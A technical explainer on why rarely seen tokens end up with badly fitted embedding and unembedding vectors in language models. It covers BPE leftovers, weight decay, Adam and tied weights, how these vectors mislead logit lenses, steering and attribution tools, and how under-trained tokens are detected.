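# How poorly trained embeddings of rare tokens distort logit lenses, steering vectors, attribution and prompt search

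## Tokens, their two vectors, and the tools that use them

A large language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single byte, or a control mark such as the one that opens a document. The model stores a learned vector for every token, usually a few thousand numbers long, and training adjusts these vectors together with the rest of the network. Tokens that almost never appear in the training text end up with poorly fitted vectors.

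Poorly trained token vectors are a minor defect in ordinary use, but a bigger one for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and for red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Tools in both fields work directly with the token vectors, and many give their results as a short list of tokens. It is sometimes roughly right to read such a list as the content of the model's "thoughts", and it is an easy reading to make. But a token can also appear because its vector has an odd length or direction, regardless of what the model was computing. Users of these tools therefore need to know when a token reflects the model's processing rather than just a badly fitted vector.

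### How useless tokens get into a vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a compression algorithm. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. The procedure starts with single characters as its symbols. It counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols in a corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a fixed number of times.

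Their toy corpus has four words: *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, with a dot marking the end of each word. The first four merges are

- r + · → r·
- l + o → lo
- lo + w → low
- e + r· → er·

The word *lower* is not in the corpus, but the tokenizer can now represent it as two tokens, *low* and *er·*. The method is appealing because it encodes common strings in few tokens and can still represent unseen words. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, popularised a version that starts from bytes, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Google's Gemma 4 has 262,144.

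A merge adds a symbol to the vocabulary without removing any. After the third step, *lo* is still in the vocabulary, although every *lo* in the corpus is now part of *low*. Sennrich and colleagues reported in a footnote that their vocabulary contained "safeguar", although every occurrence of it in the training text had been merged into "safeguard". They saw no such symbols at test time and thought the problem would be easy to fix. These leftovers are common in larger vocabularies. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), the standard work on finding such tokens, gives the example of " TheNitrome" in GPT-2's vocabulary, an intermediate step in building the username " TheNitromeFan". (The leading space is part of the token, since most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it.) Deleting leftovers can break other words. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues removed the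 merge that produces "rastructure" from the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The tokenizer could then no longer build "Infrastructure" and split it into three pieces that the model failed to handle.

BPE also considers only raw frequency, so one strange document can add a token to the vocabulary. The tokenizer of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, has several long tokens made of run-together *lorem ipsum* text. Land and Bartolo traced them to a single file that illustrates how long a variable name in Java may be. *From Where Words Come* (2026) sorted the under-trained tokens of a smaller StarCoder2 model by hand, found that 44% were variable names or parts of them, and attributed this to overfitting to large code repositories.

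This matters mainly because the model often trains on different text from its tokenizer. Developers build the tokenizer first, on a smaller sample, and many reuse somebody else's. EleutherAI's GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 both reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on other data, and Land and Bartolo found clearly more under-trained tokens in both than in GPT-2 itself. One of the additional tokens is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username that made the phenomenon famous in 2023, which passes their test in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer was built on the same dataset as the model, and the model has very few under-trained tokens. The OLMo models use that tokenizer but trained on different data, and they have many more.

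Mismatched data is probably only part of the explanation. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two multilingual tokenizers that were built from the same corpus and share the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one kept merging pieces of words, while the other switched to merging whole words into phrases. When a small Llama-style model was trained with each, the phrase tokenizer left far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of dummy tokens that never occurred in training. So the choice of what to merge at the rare end of the vocabulary makes a difference even when the corpus is the same.

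### From a row of E to a logit

Each token has two vectors. The model starts its computation from the embedding $e_i$ (row $i$ of a matrix $E$) when token $i$ appears in the input, and uses the unembedding $u_i$ (row $i$ of a matrix $U$) to score token $i$ as a candidate for the next token.

Take the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", which *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, runs through a small Gemma 3 model with 34 layers. The last token is " has". Its embedding becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to:

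$$h^{0} = e_i, \qquad h^{\ell+1} = h^{\ell} + F^{\ell}(h^{\ell}, \text{earlier positions})$$

Here $F^{\ell}$ stands for everything layer $\ell$ computes, including attention, the mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions such as " webs". After the last layer $L$ the model normalizes the vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard length, and multiplies it by $U$:

$$z = U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L}), \qquad z_j = u_j \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h^{L})$$

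Each $z_j$ is a logit, the score of token $j$. The softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities for the next token.

The model uses a row of $E$ only when that row's token is in the input, but it uses every row of $U$ at every position of every text, even the rows for tokens that never occur. A start-of-text token is an extreme case, since it is constantly in the input and the model should never output it. Land and Bartolo found clear signs that the start-of-text token of Jamba, a model from AI21, had been present in training, but the highest probability their prompts could get the model to give it was about one in a hundred million.

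The residual stream is a sum, so $e_i$ is still one of its terms at the end, along with everything the layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the route straight from embedding to unembedding the direct path. With no layers in between, the best a model can do with this path is guess the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". $U$ is therefore not the inverse of $E$. Applying $U$ to a token's embedding ought to give the token's likely successors, and there is no reason to expect it to return the token itself.

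Many models nevertheless use one matrix for both jobs to reduce their size, a design called tied weights. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the smallest model of EleutherAI's Pythia family, which keeps the two matrices separate, they hold over 73% of all parameters. GPT-2, Gemma and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters use tied weights, while the larger Qwen3 models, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate matrices. Lopardo and colleagues also compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B and found that the shared matrix was closer to the untied output matrix than to the input one. After they fitted the best linear map between the matrices, the tied vectors had an average similarity of 0.72 to the untied output vectors and 0.53 to the untied input vectors. A tool that works on the input side of a tied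 model is therefore using vectors shaped more by predicting tokens than by representing them as input.

### Length, angle and crowding

Two measurements describe most of what can be wrong with a token vector. The norm $\lVert x \rVert$ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine of two vectors,

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert},$$

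compares direction only: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions. A logit combines the two, since $z_j = \lVert u_j \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{norm}(h) \rVert \cos(u_j, \mathrm{norm}(h))$. The middle factor is the same for every token, so the ranking at a given position depends on the length of each $u_j$ and on its angle to the state. A token can come first because the state points its way, or because its vector is unusually long and the state points only vaguely its way.

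The norm of an *embedding* has a less direct effect, because each layer normalizes the residual stream before using it. A very short $e_i$ therefore reaches the first layer at about the usual length. But it stays short in the stream itself, where the layers' outputs soon outweigh it.

In thousands of dimensions, two random vectors are almost exactly at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of GPT-J, their cosine is typically within 0.02 of zero. Token vectors are not random, and in some models they cluster on one side of the space, which is called anisotropy. In *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) found that nearly all of GPT-J's embeddings are about 2 units long and that their mean is 1.718 units from the origin. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the mean would be close to zero. These lengths imply an average cosine of roughly $(1.718/2)^2 \approx 0.74$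 between pairs of tokens, so a cosine of 0.7 between two GPT-J embeddings is not evidence that the tokens are related.

Average cosine varies widely among newer models. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, reports 0.45 for the input embeddings of SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.01 for DeepSeek-V3. Shravan also measures anisotropy by the length of the mean vector, which is harder to interpret. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B this length is about 22, far more than for the other models, yet the average cosine is only 0.05. Both can be true if the individual embeddings are very long, and in that case the long mean vector is little evidence of crowding.

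The usual precaution is to subtract the mean vector before comparing directions. After this, the nearest neighbours of "run" in the models Shravan examined are mostly variants such as "Run", " run" and ".run", and "running" and "runner" are not among the closest. Even in well-trained embeddings, closeness reflects meaning less than people tend to assume.

### Rare, under-trained, untrained, unreachable, glitch

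Writers on this subject use these five words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. They refer to different facts, and checking each takes different evidence.

| Label | What it means | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The token seldom occurs in some given body of text | Count it |
| Under-trained | Training showed the token so seldom that its vectors are poorly fitted | Inspect the vectors, ideally alongside training counts |
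| Untrained | The token never occurred in training | Training counts, or a reason why it could not occur |
| Unreachable | No text makes the tokenizer produce the token | Decode the token to text, encode that text again, and see whether the same token comes back |
| Glitch | The model misbehaves when the token is in the input | Prompt the model |

Rarity depends on the corpus, so a token can be common in the tokenizer's training data and nearly absent from the model's, as happened with GPT-J. Rarer tokens are less well trained, but the decline is gradual, with no fixed count below which a token becomes under-trained.

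The design alone guarantees that some tokens are untrained. The byte values F5 to FF never appear in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding of text, and developers often reserve empty slots for later use. GPT-J's matrices have 50,400 rows for 50,257 tokens, so 143 rows match no token but still produce a logit at every step. Land and Bartolo also expected control tokens like `<mask>` to be untrained, but in many cases they found signs of training, probably because programming guides mention these tokens in plain text.

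Unreachable tokens are often untrained too, as are over 1,400 manually added emoji tokens in Cohere's Command R models. But reachability depends on the current tokenizer software, so a token that is unreachable now may still have vectors that were trained. OLMo has more than 200 unreachable tokens made of spaces and line breaks, and many of them appeared in the training data. Land and Bartolo traced this discrepancy partly to an incompatible change in a software library.

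"Glitch" is the label that causes most trouble, because it describes behaviour and people use it as if it named a cause. Land and Bartolo prompt a model to repeat a token and count the token as confirmed if the model gives it under 1% probability, which typically catches 0.1–1% of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues ask for more. A token must survive repetition, spelling and a count of its characters, and anything that fails one of the three is a glitch token. By that standard they label between 12% and 20% of the vocabulary in ten models. Most of those can hardly be tokens that training missed. The input never shows a model the letters inside a token, so a perfectly common token can fail a spelling test. (Dropping the character count does not close the gap; tokens that fail only that test are 15–29% of the set.)

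The same token can also behave differently in models that share a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues count 22,026 glitch tokens in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 15,878 in the 70-billion-parameter version, which has an identical vocabulary. Li and colleagues, in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), found that the Llama 2 models have only 1,070 glitch tokens in common, an overlap of about a third. A published list of glitch tokens is therefore a poor guide to which vectors are badly fitted, even for a model in the same family.

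### Where the tools meet the vectors

A logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, applies the final normalization and $U$, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, and this involves $E$ or $U$ when they build the vector from token vectors or decode it into tokens to interpret it. An attribution method works backwards from a chosen logit, and so from a row of $U$, and divides the credit among internal features and input tokens, whose initial vectors are rows of $E$. The usual, gradient-based form of prompt search computes which change to an input vector would most favour the desired output, then compares that change with the rows of $E$ to choose the next token to try.

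Newer tools have the same dependence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which multiplies the state by a matrix $J_\ell$, the average effect of layer $\ell$ on the final layer, before applying $U$. This avoids the logit lens's assumption that all layers use the same coordinates. But the J-lens vector for token $i$ is the $i$-th row of $U J_\ell$, so a defect in $u_i$ can carry over into it.

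The spider prompt is an example of a good result. In *J-Space*'s run, the logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. This sequence makes sense, but it is convincing partly because the reader already knows the answer. An intervention gives stronger evidence that the "spider" token in a readout corresponds to something the model was using. When Anthropic's researchers swapped the J-lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

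At the other extreme, a token may get a high score from almost any state, on any prompt, so its score gives no information about the particular prompt. A constant high score doesn't prove that the token's vector is bad, because "the" also scores well nearly everywhere, with good reason. The token's text isn't reliable evidence of a bad vector either. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analysed the output matrix of Qwen2.5-1.5B and found clusters of ethically troubling vocabulary along some of its dominant directions. A reader who saw those tokens in a readout might well dismiss them as junk, but the paper interprets their prominence as a sign that the training data contained too much of such text.

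## How training leaves rare tokens with unusual vectors

Training starts by filling $E$ and $U$ with small random numbers, then runs the model on one batch of text after another. At each step it computes the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the derivative that gives this direction. A rare token's embedding almost never receives a gradient, but its unembedding receives one at every position of every text, and the resulting update nearly always lowers the token's score.

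### Input rows shrink or stand still

If a batch doesn't contain token $i$, the gradient of $e_i$ is exactly zero, because the model never used that row. What happens to the row then depends on weight decay, a standard measure against overgrown parameters, which multiplies each parameter by a number slightly below 1 at every step. In AdamW, the update rule (optimizer) most often used for language models, this number is $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If the token never occurs, the length of its row after $T$ steps is

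$$\lVert e_i^{(T)} \rVert = \lVert e_i^{(0)} \rVert \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \eta_t \lambda) \approx \lVert e_i^{(0)} \rVert \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\Big).$$

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the row by 0.99997. About 5% of the initial length is left after 100,000 steps, and about 0.01% after 300,000. The row keeps its random initial direction throughout.

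Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked the formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training data. The model has 251 input rows with lengths below 10⁻⁶. None of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did appear has a row with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. The sample is less than a ten-thousandth of the training text, so it is weak evidence that the 251 tokens never appeared in training. The row lengths are better evidence, because 250 of the 251 lie between 3.23 and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². That is about what the formula gives for the model's 1.2 million steps, and the remaining spread matches that of random initial vectors. Even one appearance would have updated a row and moved its length away from the others. The remaining row, with a length of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷,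 may belong to a token that appeared once or twice partway through training.

Even normalization can't bring rows this short to a normal length, because it adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁵, to the mean squared entry to avoid dividing by zero. If the vectors have 2,048 entries, any vector much shorter than about 0.05 (or 0.14 with the larger constant) is still short after normalization. The first layer then gets almost nothing from the token itself, and the model's vector at that position comes from attention to earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues found that one layer of attention is enough to bring the vector back to a normal length in an ordinary transformer.

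The rows of rare tokens end up smaller than those of frequent tokens but larger than those of tokens that never occur. Adam-type optimizers take steps of roughly the same size however small the gradient is, so a row that receives mostly noisy gradients grows like a random walk. Decay stops the growth at a typical entry size of about $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, simulated a single entry under these conditions. When it received a gradient at only one update in a hundred, it settled at about half the size it reached with a gradient at every update. At two million tokens per batch, that rate corresponds to a token that occurs about once in 200 million. They also trained small networks with decay on the input rows, and the rows of frequent tokens came within a few percent of the predicted size. Those of intermediate-frequency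 tokens reached 0.69 times that size and those of rare tokens 0.36 times, while the rows of tokens absent from the text shrank toward zero.

### Which models decay their embeddings

Land and Bartolo report that the first version of OLMo used no weight decay and that version 1.7 decayed its embeddings, which left the rows of untrained tokens near zero. OLMo 2 uses weight decay but exempts its embeddings because, according to its technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), decay made them too short for stable training. The gradient through a normalization step is inversely proportional to the length of its input, so short embeddings produce large gradients in the early layers. With the exemption, the team's "spike score", a measure of sudden jumps during training, fell from 0.16 to 0.092. The exemption covers only the input matrix, and the output matrix still decays in the official configuration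 that Nakatsuka and Kubo describe.

An untrained row in OLMo 2 therefore keeps its initial length while the rows around it grow. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the typical entry of the input matrix rose from 0.020 at the start to 0.153 after 300,000 steps, so a row that never moved would have about an eighth of the typical length without having shrunk. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, the cause is different: the training code applies decay only to weights that the current batch uses. Land and Bartolo found that the rows of under-trained tokens in these models are also short but clearly not zero.

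Many developers don't document whether they apply weight decay to embeddings. Rows with a length of 10⁻⁶ or less suggest that they do, because it is hard to see how a row could get that short without decay. Liu and colleagues searched 291 open model repositories for such rows, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. Of the 190 with untied weights, 67 had some, including Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Moonshot's Kimi-Linear-48B-Base. The affected tokens include pieces of Telugu and Basque words in the Nemotron models and, in Kimi-Linear, the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. The absence of near-zero rows in an untied model doesn't show that its embeddings were exempt from decay, because all its tokens may have appeared in the training data.

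### Why tokens that are never correct share a direction

For the output side, write $h$ for the normalized final state at some position and $t$ for the token that actually comes next. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_t, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j \cdot h)}.$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit of token $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The logit is $u_i \cdot h$, so

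$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h.$$

Training moves $u_i$ against this gradient, so the row moves toward $h$ in proportion to $1 - p_i$ when token $i$ is correct, and away from $h$ in proportion to $p_i$ when another token is correct.

Suppose a token is correct once in a million positions, and the model starts by giving each of 50,000 tokens the same probability. Over a million positions, the token's row gets one pull of strength close to 1 and 999,999 pushes of strength 1/50,000, which add up to about 20. The pushes outweigh the pull until the token's average probability has dropped to roughly one in a million, where the two balance. If the token is never correct, there is no pull to balance the pushes.

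The total push on such a row is the sum of $p_i h$ over all positions. States differ from text to text, but their mean is usually nonzero and much of the variation around it cancels in the sum, so the row drifts away from the mean state. Other untrained tokens start with nearly the same small probability everywhere and receive nearly the same pushes, so their rows drift the same way, producing the common direction $v$. Land and Bartolo point out that the model can also use $v$ to suppress these tokens, because a constant component of the residual stream opposed to $v$ reliably gives every token along $v$ a very low logit. They call this account a working hypothesis, though the method they built on it works well in practice.

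How far the drift can go depends on where the hidden states lie. Gao, He and colleagues (2019) proved in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* that if some direction has a negative inner product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling as an untrained row grows along that direction, so the optimal row is infinitely long. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the states, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They argue that layer normalization makes this almost certain. Standard layer normalization subtracts the average entry, which puts every vector on a flat plane through the origin, and then adds a learned shift that moves the plane off the origin. RMSNorm, the simpler version used in OLMo 2 and many other recent models, only rescales the vectors, so whether such a direction exists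 depends on the states themselves.

A second theorem extends the argument to words that are rare but not absent. Almost all the text contains neither of two given rare words, so most of their loss is the same function and the best positions for their rows are close together. Both theorems assume that everything except the one row stays fixed. In real training the other parameters change too, and weight decay keeps the rows finite, so the theorems explain the direction of the drift better than they predict its size.

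### Tied weights

In a tied model, a single row receives both kinds of gradient, so the output gradient updates it at every step even if the token never occurs. None of the 101 tied models in the survey by Liu and colleagues had a near-zero row for a token that text can produce. To check the cause, they trained four small models with every combination of tying and embedding decay, on data that left out 500 of the tokens. The unseen input rows shrank only in the untied model with decay, where they matched the formula to five significant digits. That model's output rows for the same tokens kept a normal size. The survey found the same split in released models, where 92% of the 979 near-zero input rows belong to tokens whose output row is at least 0.3 times the median length.

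When someone types an untrained token into a model with tied embeddings, the first layer receives a vector that training shaped only to give that token a low output score. In an untied model, the first layer receives a vector that is either close to zero or left over from random initialization. Glitch tokens in the two kinds of model may therefore fail for different reasons.

The output side has the larger influence on ordinary tokens too. Lopardo and colleagues found that gradients from the output layer dominate the shared matrix early in training. In an untied OLMo-1B, the average cosine similarity between a row and its initial value fell to 0.56 for output rows after 20,000 steps, but only to 0.87 for input rows. Scaling up the input gradients in a tied model made its matrix less like an output matrix, which is good evidence that the gradient imbalance causes the resemblance.

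### From rare tokens to a crowded vocabulary

Most tokens in a large vocabulary are fairly rare, so the same push might explain why whole vocabularies crowd to one side of the space. Gao and colleagues proposed this explanation and called the effect representation degeneration. They trained a standard transformer with tied input and output embeddings to translate English into German and found that the cosine between two word vectors was almost always positive. Plotted in two dimensions, the vectors formed a narrow cone. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that learns them from neighbouring words, spread around the origin, as did the class vectors of a network that recognizes handwritten digits. A digit classifier has ten classes of similar frequency, so the contrast fits the explanation, but these systems differ in many other ways.

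Their remedy was to add the average cosine between pairs of word vectors to the loss as a penalty. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, by 2.0 points on WikiText-2, a small Wikipedia benchmark. It also raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by about one point. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that degeneration can still occur under certain conditions despite the penalty.

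Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested the role of rare tokens by intervening. They trained a six-layer model on WikiText-103, a larger version of the benchmark, and froze the vectors of the rarest 20% of tokens at their initial values. They measured evenness with an isotropy score,

$$I(W) = \frac{\min_a Z(a)}{\max_a Z(a)}, \qquad Z(a) = \sum_i \exp(w_i \cdot a),$$

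where $w_i$ are the token vectors and $a$ runs over the principal directions of the matrix. A score of 1 means that no direction stands out. Freezing raised the score from 0.293 to 0.739. Perplexity on frequent tokens improved slightly, from 16.58 to 16.48, while perplexity on the frozen tokens went from 814 to 3,018, as one would expect.

The score also approaches 1 when vectors are merely short, because all the exponentials are then close to 1. This may account for some of the gain among the frozen rows. But the score for frequent tokens, whose rows were free to move, rose from 0.426 to 0.840. When the researchers unfroze the rare rows partway through training, the frequent rows became less evenly spread again and more similar to the rare ones.

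They then split the gradient of a rare row into three parts: the pull toward states where the token is correct, the push away from states where a common token is correct, and the push away from states where another rare token is correct. Blocking the push from other rare tokens changed little. With the push from common tokens active, perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high as with that push blocked. Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens this push in proportion to how seldom the token has appeared recently:

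| WikiText-103 | Standard training | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens | 15.51 | 15.51 |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 439 | 75 |
| Isotropy score | 0.377 | 0.813 |
| Distinct rare tokens in generated text (human text: 300) | 91 | 345 |

The gate acts only on the token's row, so the model can still learn to avoid a token by changing its hidden states. The row of a token that never occurs gets almost no push and stays close to its random starting point. Gating should therefore prevent most of the common direction from forming, though Yu and colleagues didn't study untrained tokens separately. Overall perplexity didn't change, so the gain came almost entirely on rare tokens.

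### The optimizer's part

There is a gap in the story so far. At each position the probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one token is correct, so the gradients of all the output rows cancel:

$$\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,h = (1 - 1)\,h = 0.$$

Plain gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the many small pushes exactly cancel the one large pull, and the average output row cannot move. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) uses this point to argue that the "common enemy effect", in which every row except the correct one moves away from the current state, cannot shift the mean by itself. An influential earlier paper by Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) had shown that crowding is mostly a common shift of all vectors away from the origin, and that the vectors look almost perfectly even once their mean is subtracted. It attributed the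 shift to the common enemy effect.

Adam breaks the cancellation because it divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients, so parameters with small gradients still move. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this average for token rows and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token 10,000 times rarer than another therefore has an effective learning rate about 100 times higher. This makes the updates to rare rows larger, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the mean drifts away from the hidden states. The explanation also fits the freezing experiment, since frozen rare rows can't contribute to the drift.

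Their remedy, Coupled Adam, replaces each token's running average with the average over the whole vocabulary, so all rows share one effective learning rate. They compared it with standard Adam in tied models of several sizes:

| Parameters, training tokens | Adam | Test loss | Isotropy score | Length of mean row ÷ average row length | Correlation of row length with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
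| 125 million, 20 billion | Standard | 3.03 | 0.10 | 0.82 | −0.66 |
| | Coupled | 2.97 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 2.6 billion, 52 billion | Standard | 2.257 | 0.51 | 0.40 | −0.44 |
| | Coupled | 2.273 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| 2.6 billion, 210 billion | Standard | 2.131 | 0.34 | 0.41 | −0.52 |
| | Coupled | 2.129 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The geometry improved in every run, which is strong evidence that Adam causes most of the shift. The benefit for the model itself is less clear. Coupled Adam was slightly worse in the larger models at 52 billion tokens, and its tiny advantage at 210 billion comes from only one run with each optimizer. Some shift remained with Coupled Adam and grew with scale. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying causes it, because the cancellation holds only for gradients from the output side, but they didn't test this.

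The shift shared by *all* tokens is different from the direction shared by under-trained ones. If every output row moves by the same vector $m$, every logit changes by the same amount, $m \cdot h$, so the probabilities and the ranking stay the same. The difference between the under-trained rows and the average row can distort a ranking, and subtracting the vocabulary mean doesn't remove it.

A uniform change in the logits can still harm training if it grows without limit. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) links crowded output embeddings to runaway logits and proposes keeping the embeddings centred, either directly or through a penalty in the loss. In small-scale tests, both methods stabilized training better than weight decay and about as well as logit soft-capping, which limits the logits.

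### Crowding is not inevitable

The models trained with Coupled Adam show that a capable transformer can have evenly spread token vectors. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model with SGD. After 20 billion tokens, its isotropy score was 0.98 and its loss was 3.00, which is between the losses for Coupled Adam and standard Adam. They also cite Machina and Mercer (2024), who found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than comparable models and credited the untied weights. The near-zero average cosine between DeepSeek-V3's untied input embeddings is also consistent with this explanation, since such rows never get the shared push, but it doesn't measure how crowded the model's output rows are.

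Untied input rows can still acquire a shared component. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that between 40,000 and 300,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's training, the cosine between the rows of rare tokens and the frequency-weighted average row rose from −0.24 to 0.49. Over the same period, the model came to depend on the component that all rows share. Nakatsuka and Kubo leave the cause open, and neither weight decay nor the output gradient obviously explains it.

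Rare tokens can't be the whole explanation of crowding either. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports that ByT5 and CANINE-c, which read bytes or characters and so have no long tail of rare word pieces, seem even more anisotropic than token-based models. Those measurements are of hidden states, not token vectors, but the two are connected because the direction in which training pushes an untrained output row depends on the mean hidden state. Hidden states that crowd together for reasons unrelated to rare tokens would therefore give the untrained rows a stronger common direction.

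### Short, long or ordinary

It is tempting to look for under-trained tokens among the longest vectors, and an untrained row under a constant push might seem bound to grow. Whether it does depends on the design:

| Row of an untrained token | What acts on it | Resulting length |
|---|---|---|
| Untied input, decay on all rows (OLMoE) | Decay | Practically zero |
| Untied input, decay only on rows in the batch (GPT-NeoX, Pythia) | Nothing | Initial length |
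| Untied input, no decay (OLMo 2) | Nothing | Initial length, while trained rows grow |
| Untied output | Push at every position, usually also decay | Mostly ordinary |
| Tied | Push at every position, usually also decay | Ordinary, with no near-zero rows in the survey |

The initial scale of an embedding row matters most when neither gradients nor weight decay change the row. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1 applied only to rows in the batch, the entries of frequently used rows settle around $\sqrt{0.0003/0.2} \approx 0.039$. An unused row keeps its initial values, so it ends up about half as long as the frequently used rows if its entries started at a typical size of 0.02, and about two and a half times as long if they started at 0.1.

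For rows that do receive the push, studies differ on whether rare tokens have longer or shorter rows, but their findings can both hold. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's Coupled Adam experiments, row length correlates negatively with token frequency under standard Adam and positively under the coupled version, so changing the optimizer alone reverses the relationship. Lopardo and colleagues plotted length against frequency in OLMo-1B after 10,000 steps and found that rare tokens had shorter rows, in both the tied matrix and the untied output matrix. Length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences in their text sample, then fell for the most common tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk use raw frequency in their correlation, which lets a few extremely common tokens dominate the result, and those tokens lie on the falling part of Lopardo and colleagues' curve. The models also differ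 in their training settings, and the common shift under standard Adam lengthens rare rows in particular. GPT-2, whose unembedding has some conspicuously long rows, is therefore a poor guide to other models.

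## Finding under-trained tokens and counting them

Developers rarely publish how often each token occurred in training, so researchers usually have to look for under-trained tokens indirectly. They can examine the token vectors or ask the model to do something simple with a token, such as repeat it. Both approaches find the worst cases, but published counts of under-trained tokens vary widely, from 20 to 6,425 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

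### Check the tokenizer, rank the vectors, prompt the model

Land and Bartolo's method first decodes every token and encodes it again to find the unreachable ones. This check doesn't work on tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, because they don't decode to valid text. The method sets both groups aside because it can't build reliable test prompts for them.

The second step ranks the remaining tokens by how under-trained their vectors look. In an untied model the ranking uses the length of the input row, $\lVert e_i \rVert$, with the shortest first, because rows that training never used shrink or keep their small initial length. In a tied model it uses the direction of the output row, because training pushes the rows of unused tokens the same way. Someone first picks a set $R$ of tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved slots or the byte values F5 to FF. The score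 is the cosine distance from their average:

$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i, \qquad d_i = 1 - \cos(u_i, u_{\text{ref}}).$$

A distance near 0 means the row points along the common direction $v$. The two rankings can differ for a start-of-text token, whose output row looks untrained although its input row is normal.

Gemma's rows are so similar to one another that Land and Bartolo wondered whether this would make the comparison less reliable. They tried subtracting the mean row first and, separately, removing the strongest shared direction. For Gemma 2B, subtracting the mean raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the shared direction lowered it to 2,889. Neither change helped consistently across models, so they kept the simpler method.

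In the third step, the model has to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens. One prompt shows 19 examples of a device that echoes its input, another has an assistant explain what a phrase means, and the last repeats the token over and over. The model generates three tokens after each prompt. If the highest probability it gives to the right token at any point, across all three prompts, is below 1%, Land and Bartolo count the token as confirmed. This is a generous test, since a single probability of 1% or more clears the token.

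### The check against OLMo's training data

OLMo v1.7's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the model's vectors and behaviour with actual token counts. All their indicators correlated strongly with token frequency across ten orders of magnitude.

They also ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary, and 191 of 49,575 tokens fell below the 1% threshold. Of those 191, 175 were among the 993 tokens with the shortest input rows, so testing only those 993 found 92% of the failures with 2% of the prompting. The choice of indicator made little difference, as each of the five versions they tried led to between 175 and 179 confirmed tokens.

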